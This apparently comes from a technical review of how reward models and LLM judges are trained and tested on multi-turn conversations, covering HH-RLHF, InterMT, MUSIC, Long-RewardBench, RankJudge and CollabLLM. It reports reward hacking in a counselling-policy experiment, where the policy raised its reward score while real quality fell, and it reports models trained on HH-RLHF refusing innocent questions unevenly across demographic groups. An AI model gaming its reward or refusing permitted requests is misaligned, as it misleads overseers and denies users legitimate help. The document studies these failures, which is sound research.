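On Chatbot Arena, the user decides when to vote. Someone who sees a clear winner after one exchange can vote and leave, while someone who can't decide has a reason to continue, so longer conversations are likely to include more close comparisons than a random sample would. Users who find both models useless may leave without voting, and their conversations produce no preference.

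The website also sends each user message to both models. This keeps the comparison simple but works poorly once the conversations diverge. If one model asks which job the letter is for and the other sends a draft, "night shifts at a children's hospital" answers the question but may be confusing as a reply to the draft. A careful user can write a message that suits both, but it will be less like what they would write to a single assistant.

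Paid workers produce longer conversations because they can be asked to keep going. But they usually have to invent a task, such as writing a cover letter that nobody will send. They can judge which draft reads better more easily than whether it would get someone an interview. Payment by the task also encourages speed, which is one reason Bai and colleagues found it easier to get high-quality conversations from workers paid by the hour. Workers on Mechanical Turk, who were paid by the task, were much faster and wrote about 80% of the data.

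A small group can also dominate a large dataset. Early in the HH-RLHF project, about 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers kept working with those who wrote sophisticated and varied conversations, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. They discouraged repetition and suspect that workers who had done the task many times drifted towards more esoteric subjects. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), an outside audit of the dataset, found cooking, history and holidays among the main topics of the helpfulness data, and words such as "oregano" and "squash" among its most distinctive.

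PRISM collects preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. For the United Kingdom and the United States, it includes samples of 300 people matched to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. This makes it much better for studying whose preferences a model learns. The conversations still aren't natural, though, because participants were chatting at the request of a study.

Volunteers have no pay to earn, but they choose themselves. More than 13,500 people contributed to OpenAssistant, in 35 languages, and a project to build an open chatbot probably attracts people who already like chatbots. They may write harder technical questions than most users, and be more patient with a long answer. (Other datasets avoid recruiting raters by inferring preferences from users' reactions, which brings its own distortions.)

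### How good the HH-RLHF labels are

Bai and colleagues did not filter workers by their agreement with anyone else. In a later check of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers chose the same reply about 63% of the time. Random choices would match 50% of the time, so the chance-corrected agreement is about 0.26, a little below the agreement on single replies in UPHELD and ConTurE. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor compared with similar projects.

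The comparison probably makes the labels look slightly worse than they are. Reward models were several percentage points less accurate on these 320 comparisons than on the full test set, which suggests that the sample was unusually hard. A sample of this size also has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. On the other hand, the dataset already leaves out comparisons where workers marked their preference as very weak.

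The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained on the crowdworkers' preferences. Training partly averages out individual workers' mistakes, but not the mistakes they share. For example, workers did little fact-checking and often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work, so a reward model would learn that preference too.

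Chehbouni and colleagues measured a further problem with the red-teaming labels by reading the replies that workers had judged less harmful. They sorted 400 conversations to develop three categories, then labelled a random sample of about 4,200.

| Reply that won on harmlessness | Share of sample |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: declines for safety reasons, or explains the harm and gives advice | 11.8% |
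| Unhelpful: nonsense, a repeated question, a misunderstanding or a request for more information | 44.5% |
| Harmful: answers the harmful request or expresses harmful opinions | 43.7% |

Workers had only two replies to choose from, and the better one was often still bad. In such cases the preference may be correct, and training on it makes a harmful reply more likely relative to a worse one, but the pair gives the reward model no example of a good reply.

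The low share of acceptable replies also reflects the age of the models, and possibly the rule for continuing the chat. If a model has already explained how to pick a lock, its next two replies are likely to continue in the same way. The audit did not test this. A simple test would compare the share of winning replies that are harmful at the first turn with the share at later turns.

Some red-teaming prompts were barely harmful. One worker asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup, while others asked about violent crime. The dataset weights all of these equally and has no severity labels, because the workers had no definition of harm to follow. Chehbouni and colleagues also found terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" more often in the red-teaming data than in the helpfulness data. When they trained three small, older models on the full dataset, the models refused innocent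 questions at different rates for different demographic groups.

### InterMT: labels at both levels

InterMT is the only release in the table with separate human labels for turns and complete conversations. Its builders began with about 100,000 examples of images with text, mostly from public datasets, and turned them into 15,604 opening questions. They kept questions that seemed likely to lead to a longer exchange, for example because the request was vague or the task had several steps.

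Language models then wrote both the user messages and the replies. At each turn, they wrote ten possible user messages, and an automatic filter kept between one and three. For each of these, models sampled more than ten replies, with images from generators, editing tools or web searches, and the filter usually kept between two and four. The conversations therefore branch into a tree. If the filter keeps two user messages at every turn and three replies to each, one opening question leads to 6 conversations after one turn and 216 after three. After pruning, 52,600 conversations remained, with an average of 5.33 images each.

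InterMT's design includes continuations that HH-RLHF leaves out, but the user in them is simulated. The simulated user's instructions listed types of response, such as an emotional reaction, a challenge to the answer or the next step of a task. The assistant's instructions suggested ending with a question or proposal to keep the conversation going. InterMT's conversations are therefore long partly because of its prompts, and their length doesn't show how long real users would have kept talking.

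Thirty full-time annotators rated the conversations on scales that mostly run from 0 to 3. Four scores apply to each turn: whether text and images match, image quality, fit with the earlier conversation, and text quality. Five apply to the whole conversation:

- awareness of the context
- helpfulness and completeness
- whether the assistant recognised and completed the crucial steps
- whether text and images match throughout
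- consistency of visual style

The scoring guide for context awareness includes failures that comparing only the last replies would miss, such as a designer repeating a suggestion the user has already rejected. The annotators first scored and compared individual turns, then scored the complete conversations and chose the better of two.

Chen and colleagues report human agreement of 80.6% to 83.7% on the conversation scores and 82.8% to 86.3% on the turn scores. These are raw percentages, so they say little about agreement beyond chance if most conversations scored 2 or 3. Reviewers also sent inconsistent annotations back to be redone, which raises agreement in the finished dataset. When annotators had to write reasons, criticisms and suggestions as well, agreement rose by between 1.7 and 4.6 points on the three scores tested. (The paper's text gives a gain of 5 to 10 points, which its own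 figures don't support.)

The two levels of labels allowed Chen and colleagues to train reward models in two ways. The first uses preferences over a shared prefix, where z is the conversation up to and including the latest user message, and A and B are the preferred and rejected replies:

loss = −log σ( r(A, given z) − r(B, given z) )

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The second uses preferences over complete conversations. Only the opening question x is shared, while C and D are everything that followed in the preferred and rejected versions:

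loss = −log σ( r(C, given x) − r(D, given x) )

The first loss has the blind spot described above, because any score for the history cancels. In the second loss, only a score for the opening question cancels.

Chen and colleagues trained some models on turn preferences and others on whole-conversation preferences, using the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads text and images. They held out a tenth of the data for testing, with no opening question appearing in both parts. The models trained on turn preferences captured people's judgements better, while those trained on whole conversations often missed finer differences. Each type of model could also predict the other type of label, but transfer from whole conversations to turns was easier than the reverse. The researchers suggest that people's overall preferences are more stable, while their preferences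 at a given turn depend more on the immediate context.

The order of annotation could also explain the transfer. Annotators who have just scored every turn are likely to use those scores when judging the whole conversation, so the two labels would be similar even if a fresh reader would have judged the conversation differently. Having one group rate only turns and another rate only conversations would remove this influence.

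The advantage of turn labels is compatible with the teacher experiment in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, where conversation-level labels produced better policies, because the two studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues tested how well a model predicts people's labels. A judgement about one reply is probably easier to predict than a judgement about five, and each conversation supplies several turn labels but only one overall label. A reward model could predict turn labels very well and still train a policy to draft the letter too soon.

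In another experiment, the researchers trained on only the first few turns and tested on later ones, keeping data and compute equal. Accuracy on later turns improved as training covered more early turns, but the benefit shrank for turns further beyond those in training. Labels from short conversations therefore help with somewhat longer ones, but these results give little reason to rely on them at turn 40.

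InterMT also shows why it used paid human annotators. It tested five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by having them choose the better item in pairs that annotators had already compared. The models' average accuracy was 50% to 54% on turns and 51% to 55% on whole conversations, where guessing would give 50%. Those models are now old, and the conversations included images, so the result doesn't transfer directly to current models that judge text.

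### MUSIC: making the missing pairs

*MUSIC*, from December 2025, tries to fill the gap in existing data without human labels. Li and colleagues started with the Skywork preference dataset, which consists mostly of single-turn pairs and of multi-turn pairs that differ only in the last reply. They used conversations of at most five turns and generated new pairs as follows:

1. Choose a random turn in an existing conversation and keep everything up to that point.
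2. Make two copies, one for the preferred conversation and one for the rejected one.
3. Have a simulated user write the next message in each copy, based on that copy's own history.
4. In the preferred copy, have the assistant answer the message normally.
5. In the rejected copy, have the assistant first write a different instruction that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the user's, then answer that one well.
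6. Add the messages and answers to the two copies, leaving out the altered instruction, and repeat from step 3 for up to five turns.

For instance, if the user asks for a shorter letter, the assistant in the rejected copy might instead answer a hidden request for a more formal one. The reply is fluent and about the right letter, but it isn't what the user wanted. This is a better contrast than obvious nonsense, which a reward model could detect without the user's message.

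After removing conversations longer than 2,048 tokens, the researchers had about 73,000 original pairs and 31,000 synthetic ones. They trained two reward models from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, one on the original pairs and one on both sets.

To compare the reward models, the researchers used each one to guide three-turn conversations. Each conversation opened with one of 1,000 prompts from HH-RLHF and UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems. At each turn, an untrained copy of Gemma wrote 2, 4 or 8 possible replies, and the researchers kept the one the reward model scored highest. A simulated user answered that reply before the next turn. A language model then compared the finished conversations in both orders, to reduce any preference for the first or second position.

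On both sets of prompts, the judge preferred the conversations guided by the reward model trained with *MUSIC* data. That model's lead generally grew with the number of candidates, as one would expect if it was choosing better replies and not just benefiting from a few lucky samples. Both reward models also clearly beat Gemma's default replies.

The researchers then checked that the new data hadn't lowered performance on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can choose the better of two replies, mostly in single-turn exchanges.

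| Training data | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 85.7 | 91.9 | 83.8 | 88.4 | 78.6 |
| Skywork and *MUSIC* | 87.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 | 89.7 | 82.5 |

Overall performance rose by 1.5 points, and reasoning accounts for nearly two thirds of that. Li and colleagues suggest that training on coherent conversations may help a model assess steps of reasoning. But some of the gain may come from more varied data, regardless of the number of turns. Both reward models trained for 2,500 steps of 64 pairs, so the first saw each of its pairs about 2.2 times and the second about 1.5 times. Training a third model on the first model's data plus 31,000 new single-turn pairs would help separate the two explanations.

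The synthetic pairs also have a weakness as training data for judging whole conversations. Because the rejected assistant misses the point at every turn, a reward model can often identify the worse conversation from any one exchange, without detecting that the fifth reply contradicts the first. It could even learn to rely on signs of user frustration, since the simulated user in the rejected copy receives the unsuitable answers and may ask again. Pairs in which every reply is reasonable by itself but the replies don't fit together would be more demanding training examples.

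*TurnWise* (2026) creates contrast differently, using stronger models to write the preferred replies and weaker models to write the rejected ones. One set pairs GPT-4.1 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and another pairs two sizes of Qwen 3. The researchers added this multi-turn data to the preference mix for Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Pairing models this way is cheap and usually labels the better reply as preferred, but the two models also differ in style, so training can reward the stronger model's habits along with its better answers.

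*MUSIC* depends even more heavily on one model. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote both sides of the synthetic conversations, simulated the user in the test and chose the winners. If Gemini is biased toward a certain kind of reply, the reward model can learn that bias from the training data, and Gemini will then favor the results when it judges them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their simulators and judge may be biased, and propose involving people in future work.

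In the missing test, people would read pairs of complete conversations, one guided by each reward model, and choose the better one without knowing which model guided which. A stronger version would also replace the simulated user with real people, who would each bring a real task, talk to an assistant guided by one of the reward models, and judge the final result. It would need conversations longer than three turns, because a test that stops at turn 3 can't detect trouble that a reply causes at turn 8.

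## Tests of reward models and LLM judges on long conversations

Before training a policy, a developer can test the reward model on pairs where the better item is already known. Some tests compare two replies to the same long history, where the correct choice depends on an earlier message. For example, the replies might be two drafts of a letter, one of which asks for day work even though the user mentioned night shifts twenty messages ago. Other tests compare two complete conversations that went different ways, so the model has to detect faults anywhere in either one and weigh their severity. A model that does well on one kind of test may do poorly on the other.

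Reward models also differ in their output. A scalar reward model returns a number for each candidate, while a generative one writes a verdict, usually with an explanation, much as an LLM judge does. This difference matters a good deal when inputs are long.

### Judging a reply against a long context

In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) introduced Long-RewardBench, which has contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. They took questions, texts and reference answers from existing datasets, had several language models write answers, and used automatic measures, such as overlap with a reference summary, to decide which answers were better. In half of the 1,000 pairs, the answers came from different models. In the other half, one model wrote both answers, and the researchers made one worse by changing the model's input, for example by removing the document that contained the answer. In another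 900 items, the task is to rank two to four answers.

The researchers first tested four generative judges with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They used synthetic reasoning problems and questions about a single document, with 150 items at each of seven lengths. Most judges performed well on items under 1,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens all four fell below 50%, and none consistently recovered at greater lengths. 4,000 tokens is about 3,000 words, which an assistant would pass in its tenth reply if its replies were as long as the median in *DistressBench*, about 320 words.

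Results on the full benchmark are less uniform. This table shows the percentage of pairs that each model judged correctly, rounded to the nearest whole number. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58 | 49 | 58 | 57 | 65 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61 | 57 | 60 | 64 | 70 | 81 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75 | 60 | 45 | 33 | 46 | 37 |
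| Gemma-2-27B | 44 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65 | 55 | 27 | 17 | 19 | 1 |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B after *LongRM* training | 65 | 55 | 55 | 48 | 53 | 74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54 | 48 | 35 | 23 | 45 | 25 |
| Qwen3-8B after *LongRM* training | 60 | 52 | 56 | 53 | 65 | 87 |

Two of the untrained models did best on the longest texts, but length probably did not help them. The columns differ in task as well as length. Summaries and safety questions make up 60% of the benchmark's items at 4,000 tokens, while two thirds of the items at 128,000 tokens are questions about one document or problems that involve running code. The preliminary test kept the kind of task fixed, so it is better evidence that length itself hurts performance, though it covered only four models and two tasks.

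### Why accuracy can fall below chance

A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones should still get about half the pairs right. Gemma's score of 0% must have another cause. (If it had really chosen the worse answer every time, a developer could reverse its verdicts and have a perfect judge.)

Usually the model has failed to give a usable verdict. Tang, Ji and colleagues found that judges given long inputs often did not follow the required format or gave a verdict with no basis in the text. Sometimes a judge's explanation supported one answer but its verdict named the other. A judge that gives a usable verdict on half the items, and is right on 80% of those, scores 40%. Gemma 2 can read only about 8,000 tokens at once and Con-J only about 32,000, which probably explains their worst results.

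Scalar reward models always return a number, so they avoid this problem. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, without the *LongRM* training, chose the better answer in about 72% of pairs, compared with about 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. (Both figures average the published task results, weighted by the number of pairs.) The Skywork model may also be better at ranking answers, but its result suggests that much of the collapse in the table came from judges that couldn't give a verdict, and that many of them could still have told the answers apart.

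Long-RewardBench is also a limited test of judging conversations, because its contexts are mostly documents, code and synthetic problems. A document usually states a fact once and doesn't change it, whereas a user may set a budget of £500, raise it to £700, and later drop the item altogether. A judge that can find any sentence in a long report could still apply the wrong budget.

### Training a judge to use the whole text

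Extending a model's context window with standard methods raised accuracy on long texts but lowered it on short ones. Tang, Ji and colleagues therefore developed a two-stage training method.

The first stage teaches the model to give verdicts on long texts in the right format. Correct verdicts are hard to obtain because strong models also make mistakes on long texts. The researchers therefore picked out the relevant passages and had a strong model judge the answers from those passages alone. They then put the rest of the text back as padding and trained the model to reach the strong model's verdict from the full text.

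The second stage makes verdicts and explanations match. Several strong models score each answer separately and explain their scores. The explanation that fits the most common verdict becomes the preferred example, and explanations from the least consistent verdicts become rejected examples.

Training raised Con-J's accuracy on pairs, averaged over the six lengths, from 30.7% to 58.4%, and Qwen3-8B's from 38.4% to 62.1%. Qwen3-8B lost 3.4 points on RewardBench, which has short inputs. The evidence is thin for the researchers' conclusion that their small models outperform models of around 70 billion parameters. With the ranking items included, Qwen3-8B scored 43.9 after training and Qwen2.5-72B scored 42.7 without it, and with 1,900 items a difference that small could be chance. On pairs alone, averaged over the six lengths, Qwen2.5-72B still beat every model the researchers trained.

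### Giving the judge a narrower question

Another solution is to avoid making the judge search the conversation history. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, runs MultiChallenge, a test of whether assistants keep following instructions, remember what users told them, stay consistent and edit earlier drafts reliably. When leading models of the time judged replies from the full history alone, they agreed very poorly with human raters.

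For each test conversation, a person writes a yes-or-no question about the final reply. If the user said early on that they were vegetarian, the question might be "Is the suggested meal free of meat?" The judge can answer this without finding the earlier message, so it can be weaker than the model it grades. Gupta and Siegel (2026) report in *MultiChallenge Update* that switching the judge to Gemini 2.5 Pro raised its agreement with people by more than 5 percentage points over the previous system. They also revised 54 tasks, partly to remove cases where several replies could be right. Gemini 2.5 Pro is older than the highest-scoring model on the benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro, which passed 65.67% of the tests.

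Writing questions for each conversation works well when the history is fixed. In reinforcement learning, however, every conversation is new, so nobody has written a question for it, and a second model would have to work out what matters. The questions also cover only the final reply, so an assistant that wasted ten turns would pass as long as its last message was right.

### Finding one mistake in two conversations

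Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, tested 21 language models on whole conversations. Each item contains two conversations about the same source, such as a machine-learning paper or a company's annual report. In one of them, the assistant makes one of seven mistakes in a single turn:

- contradicting something it said earlier
- evading the main question
- burying the answer in a muddled reply
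- inventing an answer that the source doesn't contain
- forgetting an instruction from earlier in the conversation
- guessing what an ambiguous question means instead of asking
- refusing a question that the source answers

GPT-5.5 wrote the two conversations in each pair separately, but gave the assistant the same kind of difficulty in both. For example, if the assistant in the worse conversation guesses what an ambiguous question means, the assistant in the better one also gets an ambiguous question but asks the user to clarify. Because the conversations differ in other ways too, the judge can't find the mistake just by looking for where they differ. GPT-5.5 also checked each pair for other mistakes and unsupported claims, and 821 of the 1,200 pairs passed.

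A judge gets credit only if it names the better conversation, the turn with the mistake and the type of mistake. In a three-turn conversation, a random answer is right 2.4% of the time (1 in 42), compared with 50% when the judge only has to choose a conversation. A judge that chooses the better conversation 90% of the time, finds the right turn in 90% of those cases, and names the right type of mistake in 75% of the cases that remain would have a joint accuracy of 61%. This score is not directly comparable to a 72% on Long-RewardBench because the two measure different things. The same judge would score 90% if it only had to choose between conversations.

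The researchers report the main results as Elo ratings, which put judges and pairs on the same scale. If a judge has rating J and a pair has rating Q, the formula gives the judge's chance of getting all three parts right as

1 / (1 + 10^((Q − J)/400))

Unnecessary refusals were among the easiest mistakes to detect, with a median rating of 849, and guessing instead of asking was the hardest, at 1,525. The formula implies the following success rates on a typical pair of each kind.

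| Judge | Elo rating | Unnecessary refusal | Guessing instead of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,959 | 99.8% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,867 | 99.7% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,510 | 98% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,307 | 93% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 38% | 1% |

These ratings are rough estimates. The project page for Layer 6 AI's *RankJudge* describes them as meaningful only as a ranking, and the researchers excluded some pairs before calculating them.

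### The clarifying question again

The hardest mistake for judges to catch in *RankJudge* is the one from the cover-letter case, where the assistant drafts the letter without asking which job it is for. A developer who uses a mid-ranked judge to reward clarifying questions might therefore get an unreliable reward.

The excluded pairs suggest that the problem is larger than the ratings show. Tang, Liu and colleagues dropped pairs that all 21 judges got right or all got wrong, because such pairs can't help rank the judges. That removed 41 of the 178 pairs about guessing. The weakest judges almost never named this mistake, so all 21 probably got most of those 41 pairs wrong.

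Some of the labels could also be wrong. The researchers checked 120 pairs by hand and found 17 with a wrong or debatable label. Eleven of the 17 were about guessing, although such pairs made up only a fifth of those available for checking. People can disagree about whether a question is ambiguous enough to need clarification. The checkers could see the intended answer and the judges' explanations, so their audit doesn't show how often a person reading the two conversations for the first time would find the mistake.

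Weak judges often mislabelled other mistakes as evasion. The weakest overused that label by about 42 percentage points. Some weak judges may have detected a mistake but given it the wrong label. The ranking of judges stayed almost the same when the type of mistake was ignored, so the strict scoring doesn't seem to have favoured judges that were merely better at labelling.

The model that writes a test also has an advantage in judging it. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 write 150 new pairs, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third, while the other judges stayed in nearly the same order. *MUSIC* has the same risk because Li and colleagues used one model as both writer and judge.

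The newest judges in *RankJudge* date from spring 2026, and later models may have overcome these weaknesses. But a newer model isn't always a better judge. Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.6, and four rewritten prompts didn't close the gap. The researchers suspect that Opus 4.7, which varies how long it reasons, often reached a verdict too quickly.

### Longer tasks and spoken conversations

The conversations that *RankJudge* prints in full have only three turns. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested longer exchanges, in which an assistant uses tools such as search or booking services. Its benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, compares complete records of the assistant's work, which average 10.6 turns and have at most 64. Some of the worse records contain realistic failures, such as repeating a failed tool call unchanged. Others are copies of good records with small edits,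 so a judge can't reject them for length or style.

Scalar reward models, generative reward models and LLM judges all became much less accurate on long records. Length is probably not the only cause, because the longer records mostly involve planning or recovering from errors, and people also agreed less about those. Two annotators had a kappa of 0.71 on planning and 0.75 on error recovery, compared with 0.86 on refusing unsafe requests. These figures are high partly because the researchers had already discarded pairs on which a panel of language models gave unclear results.

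On spoken dialogues, a reward model can agree with the labels more often than people do. The reward model in *SDiaReward* learned from about 11,600 pairs of dialogues. Most pairs compare a recording of real people with a synthetic version of the same words. The rest compare a formal script with a more conversational one, both read by the same synthetic voices. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which each model chose the labelled winner.

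| Model | Real against synthetic speech | Conversational against formal script |
|---|---|---|
| *SDiaReward*, 7 billion parameters | 96.6 | 97.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6 | 98.8 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 51.1 | 98.0 |

People who listened to 20 randomly chosen pairs agreed with the labels only 76.7% of the time. The sample is small, with a standard error of 9.5 points, but the reward model may have learned the labeling rule, that real speech is better, more thoroughly than it learned what listeners like. It also scored between 91% and 98% on speech from three generators not used in its training, so it did not depend on the quirks of one generator.

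The synthetic version also differs from the real one throughout, so a model can choose correctly from a few seconds of sound without remembering earlier turns.

### Judges that agree with each other, and with people

Language models can agree closely with each other as judges. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark for understanding long dialogues, three judges made 77,481 decisions about other models' answers. Any two of them agreed 94.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.835. This is far higher than the agreement among people in most of the studies described earlier, but it doesn't show that the judges were right. If all 21 judges in *RankJudge* overlooked the same missing question, they would agree perfectly on that pair.

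Comparing judges with people is more informative but easy to do unfairly. Suppose each rater independently answers a yes-or-no question correctly 75% of the time. Two raters then agree on 62.5% of questions. The majority vote of five raters is right about 90% of the time, so a judge that is also right 75% of the time agrees with that vote on about 70% of questions. Comparing the 70% with the 62.5% makes the judge look better than a human rater, although the two are equally accurate.

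*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) shows that this kind of comparison often makes judges seem to match or surpass people when human raters disagree. Its tests of recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, used summaries of code and descriptions of code changes, so they don't show how large the effect is in conversations. The effect is likely to matter there, because people often disagree about conversations, and Subasic and colleagues found that judges did better on UPHELD where people agreed. A fairer test compares the judge and one rater each with the majority vote of the remaining raters.

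### What benchmark accuracy says about training

A benchmark uses a fixed set of replies, but a policy in training keeps writing new ones and moves towards whatever scores highly. If a reward model overrates an unusual feature, the mistake hardly affects its benchmark accuracy, because few test replies have that feature. During training, however, that feature can become the most common one in the policy's replies.

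In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with 35 billion parameters to write the next reply in counselling conversations, using a reward model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists. The reward model's score kept rising over 200 training steps, but the policy's score on MindEval, a separate test of multi-turn mental-health conversations, reached 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of the policy's replies began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start. Opening with "Okay" becomes odd only when most replies do it, and a reward model given one reply at a time can't measure how often that happens.

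The researchers then added penalties during training. Every five steps, another language model read 32 recent replies with their scores and looked for habits that the reward model seemed to score highly. It could then add a penalty for one of these habits, and a judge subtracted half a point from any reply that showed it. The policy trained this way finished at 3.80 on MindEval, although its average reward-model score over the last 50 steps was 0.92, compared with 1.00 for the first policy.

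Training over several turns with a simulated user did not prevent the problem, and neither did retraining the reward model on the habits the researchers had found. MindEval only estimates quality, so a fall in its score is strong evidence of a problem but not proof that patients would notice one.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gap between two scores. Baldo and colleagues used a common algorithm that samples 16 replies to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If a judge gives all 16 a score of 7 out of 10, the policy learns nothing from them. In one *RankJudge* experiment, judges scored each conversation separately from 1 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the better conversations more than 4 points higher on average, while the three weakest judges scored them less than 1 point higher. Ranking the judges by these separate scores also gave a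 somewhat different order from ranking them by direct comparisons.

Some evidence suggests that higher accuracy helps. Tang, Ji and colleagues had models write two answers to each of 4,000 long prompts, used a judge to pick the better one, and trained the models on the chosen answers.

| Model in training | Before training | With the original judge | With the *LongRM* judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.97 | 34.56 | 35.90 |
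| Qwen3-8B | 37.81 | 37.54 | 38.01 |

The scores are averages on LongBench, a test of understanding long texts. Training with either original judge made the model slightly worse, and training with either improved judge made it slightly better. For Qwen3-8B, a judge that scored 12.6 points higher on Long-RewardBench raised the final result by only about half a point. This kind of training gives a policy little chance to exploit the judge's mistakes, since the judge only chooses between two existing answers.

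A low benchmark score is more informative than a high one. A judge that usually overlooks missing clarifying questions is unlikely to teach a policy to ask them, but a judge that notices when they are missing in a benchmark may still fail on the conversations the policy learns to produce. Developers can check for this failure during training by having people compare conversations from the current policy and measuring how often the judge agrees with their choices.

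## Training experiments that score a turn by what follows it

Developers can show the judge what follows a reply instead of looking for a better judge. They continue the conversation after the reply, score how it turns out, and give that score to the reply, which makes the reward future-aware. Researchers have based these rewards on simulated users, questions with known answers, simulated consequences, and records of earlier conversations.

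### The multiturn-aware reward

Wu and colleagues call their version the multiturn-aware reward, and their training method, CollabLLM, is built on it. For a reply m, the reward is

MR(m) = average of R(h + m + f, g) over the possible futures f

where h is the conversation up to the user's latest message, f is one way it could continue after the reply, and g is the user's goal. R scores the whole conversation:

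R = S + J − min(λ × T, 1)

S is task success, J is the LLM judge's rating, and the rest is the length penalty described earlier, where T is the number of tokens the user reads and writes and λ is the penalty per token. Every 1,000 tokens add 0.1 to the penalty in the document task and 0.5 in the coding and maths tasks, where the penalty therefore reaches its maximum of 1 at 2,000 tokens. The assistant's side of a maths conversation still averaged 2,370 tokens after training, so towards the end of many of these conversations extra length did not increase the penalty.

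MR is the expected outcome after a reply, so it is a kind of Q-function. Ranking replies to the same history by MR avoids the error, described earlier, of adding Q values across turns.

Averaging over every possible future is impossible, so Wu and colleagues sample three continuations of each reply and stop each one after at most two further turns, a limit they call the window. Scoring one reply therefore takes up to 12 extra messages, half of them from the simulated user. S measures the work as it stands at the end of the window, so a question that improves the work only five turns later gets no credit for it.

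GPT-4o-mini plays the user. In the document task, its prompt contains the finished article that the user supposedly wants. The prompt also tells it to start with vague requests, put in little effort, make occasional mistakes, mention personal preferences, and end the chat once it is satisfied. This simulated user can answer any sensible question about what it wants, unlike a real job applicant, who may not have decided which job to apply for.

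All the continuations start from the same history, so differences between their scores come from the reply and chance. A rating of one finished conversation doesn't allow this comparison.

### The cover letter in numbers

Here is how the reward could work in the cover-letter case, with invented figures. The immediate rating again favours the draft.

| First reply | Immediate rating | Scores of three continuations | Average |
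|---|---|---|---|
| Draft at once | 0.7 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Ask which job | 0.4 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.8 |

In the first of the three continuations after the draft, the user notices that the job is missing and gets a good rewrite. In the other two, the user accepts a letter that would fit any job. All three continuations after the question end with a letter for the right job, so the look-ahead reward reverses the ranking and puts the question above the draft.

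The evidence for this pair is weak. The scores after drafting vary so much that the gap of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.21, so the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors. If 0.5 and 0.8 were the true averages, three continuations per reply would still produce the wrong ranking about 7% of the time. With six per reply, the gap would be about two standard errors, but this would take twice as much sampling.

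Such random errors partly cancel over thousands of pairs, but sorting replies by noisy scores still makes the preferred ones look better than they are. In the document data that Wu and colleagues generated for training, preferred replies had an average reward of 0.312 and rejected ones 0.246, a gap that must be partly due to random error.

The example also depends on how the simulated user behaves. If that user always noticed the missing job and requested a rewrite, drafting would average 0.9 and score higher than asking.

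### CollabLLM's results with simulated users

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks: writing a document, solving a coding problem and solving a hard maths problem. The simulated user knew the full task and revealed it gradually. They generated 500 training conversations per task and tried several training methods. The table shows results for online direct preference optimisation, which repeatedly samples new replies, ranks them by MR, and trains the policy on the resulting preference pairs. "Prompted" is the original model with instructions to ask questions and offer suggestions. Every score is out of 100.

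| Model | Document similarity | Code passing tests | Maths correct | Interactivity (documents, code, maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46, 22, 44 |
| Prompted | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62, 34, 46 |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92, 52, 60 |

The paper reports that CollabLLM improved task performance by an average of 18.5% relative to the prompted model. In absolute terms, the gains on the three tasks were 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points. On maths, CollabLLM solved 33 of 200 problems and the prompted model solved 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement is more convincing because it appears on all three tasks and because CollabLLM also wrote 8% to 18% fewer tokens.

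Interactivity rose much more, by 46.3% on average. The judge's instructions reserve the top score for an assistant that asks all the relevant questions, and part of the training reward also came from a judge of engagement. The large gain shows that training changed the model's behaviour as intended, but it is weaker evidence that users benefited.

Wu and colleagues tested whether looking ahead mattered by training versions with windows of one, two and three turns on the document task. They compared these with versions trained on three immediate rewards: a helpfulness rating, task success alone, and the full formula with no future turns. All the look-ahead versions did better on similarity, length and interactivity. Longer windows generally helped but took more computation, so they chose two turns as a compromise.

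One of their coding examples shows why. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. In one reply, the assistant immediately provides code, but the code also makes everything lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. In the other, the assistant first asks about the user's requirements. The helpfulness judge rates the code higher. Both replies score zero on task success, since the code is wrong and the question contains no code. With a window of two or three turns, the question scores much higher because it has led to working code by then.

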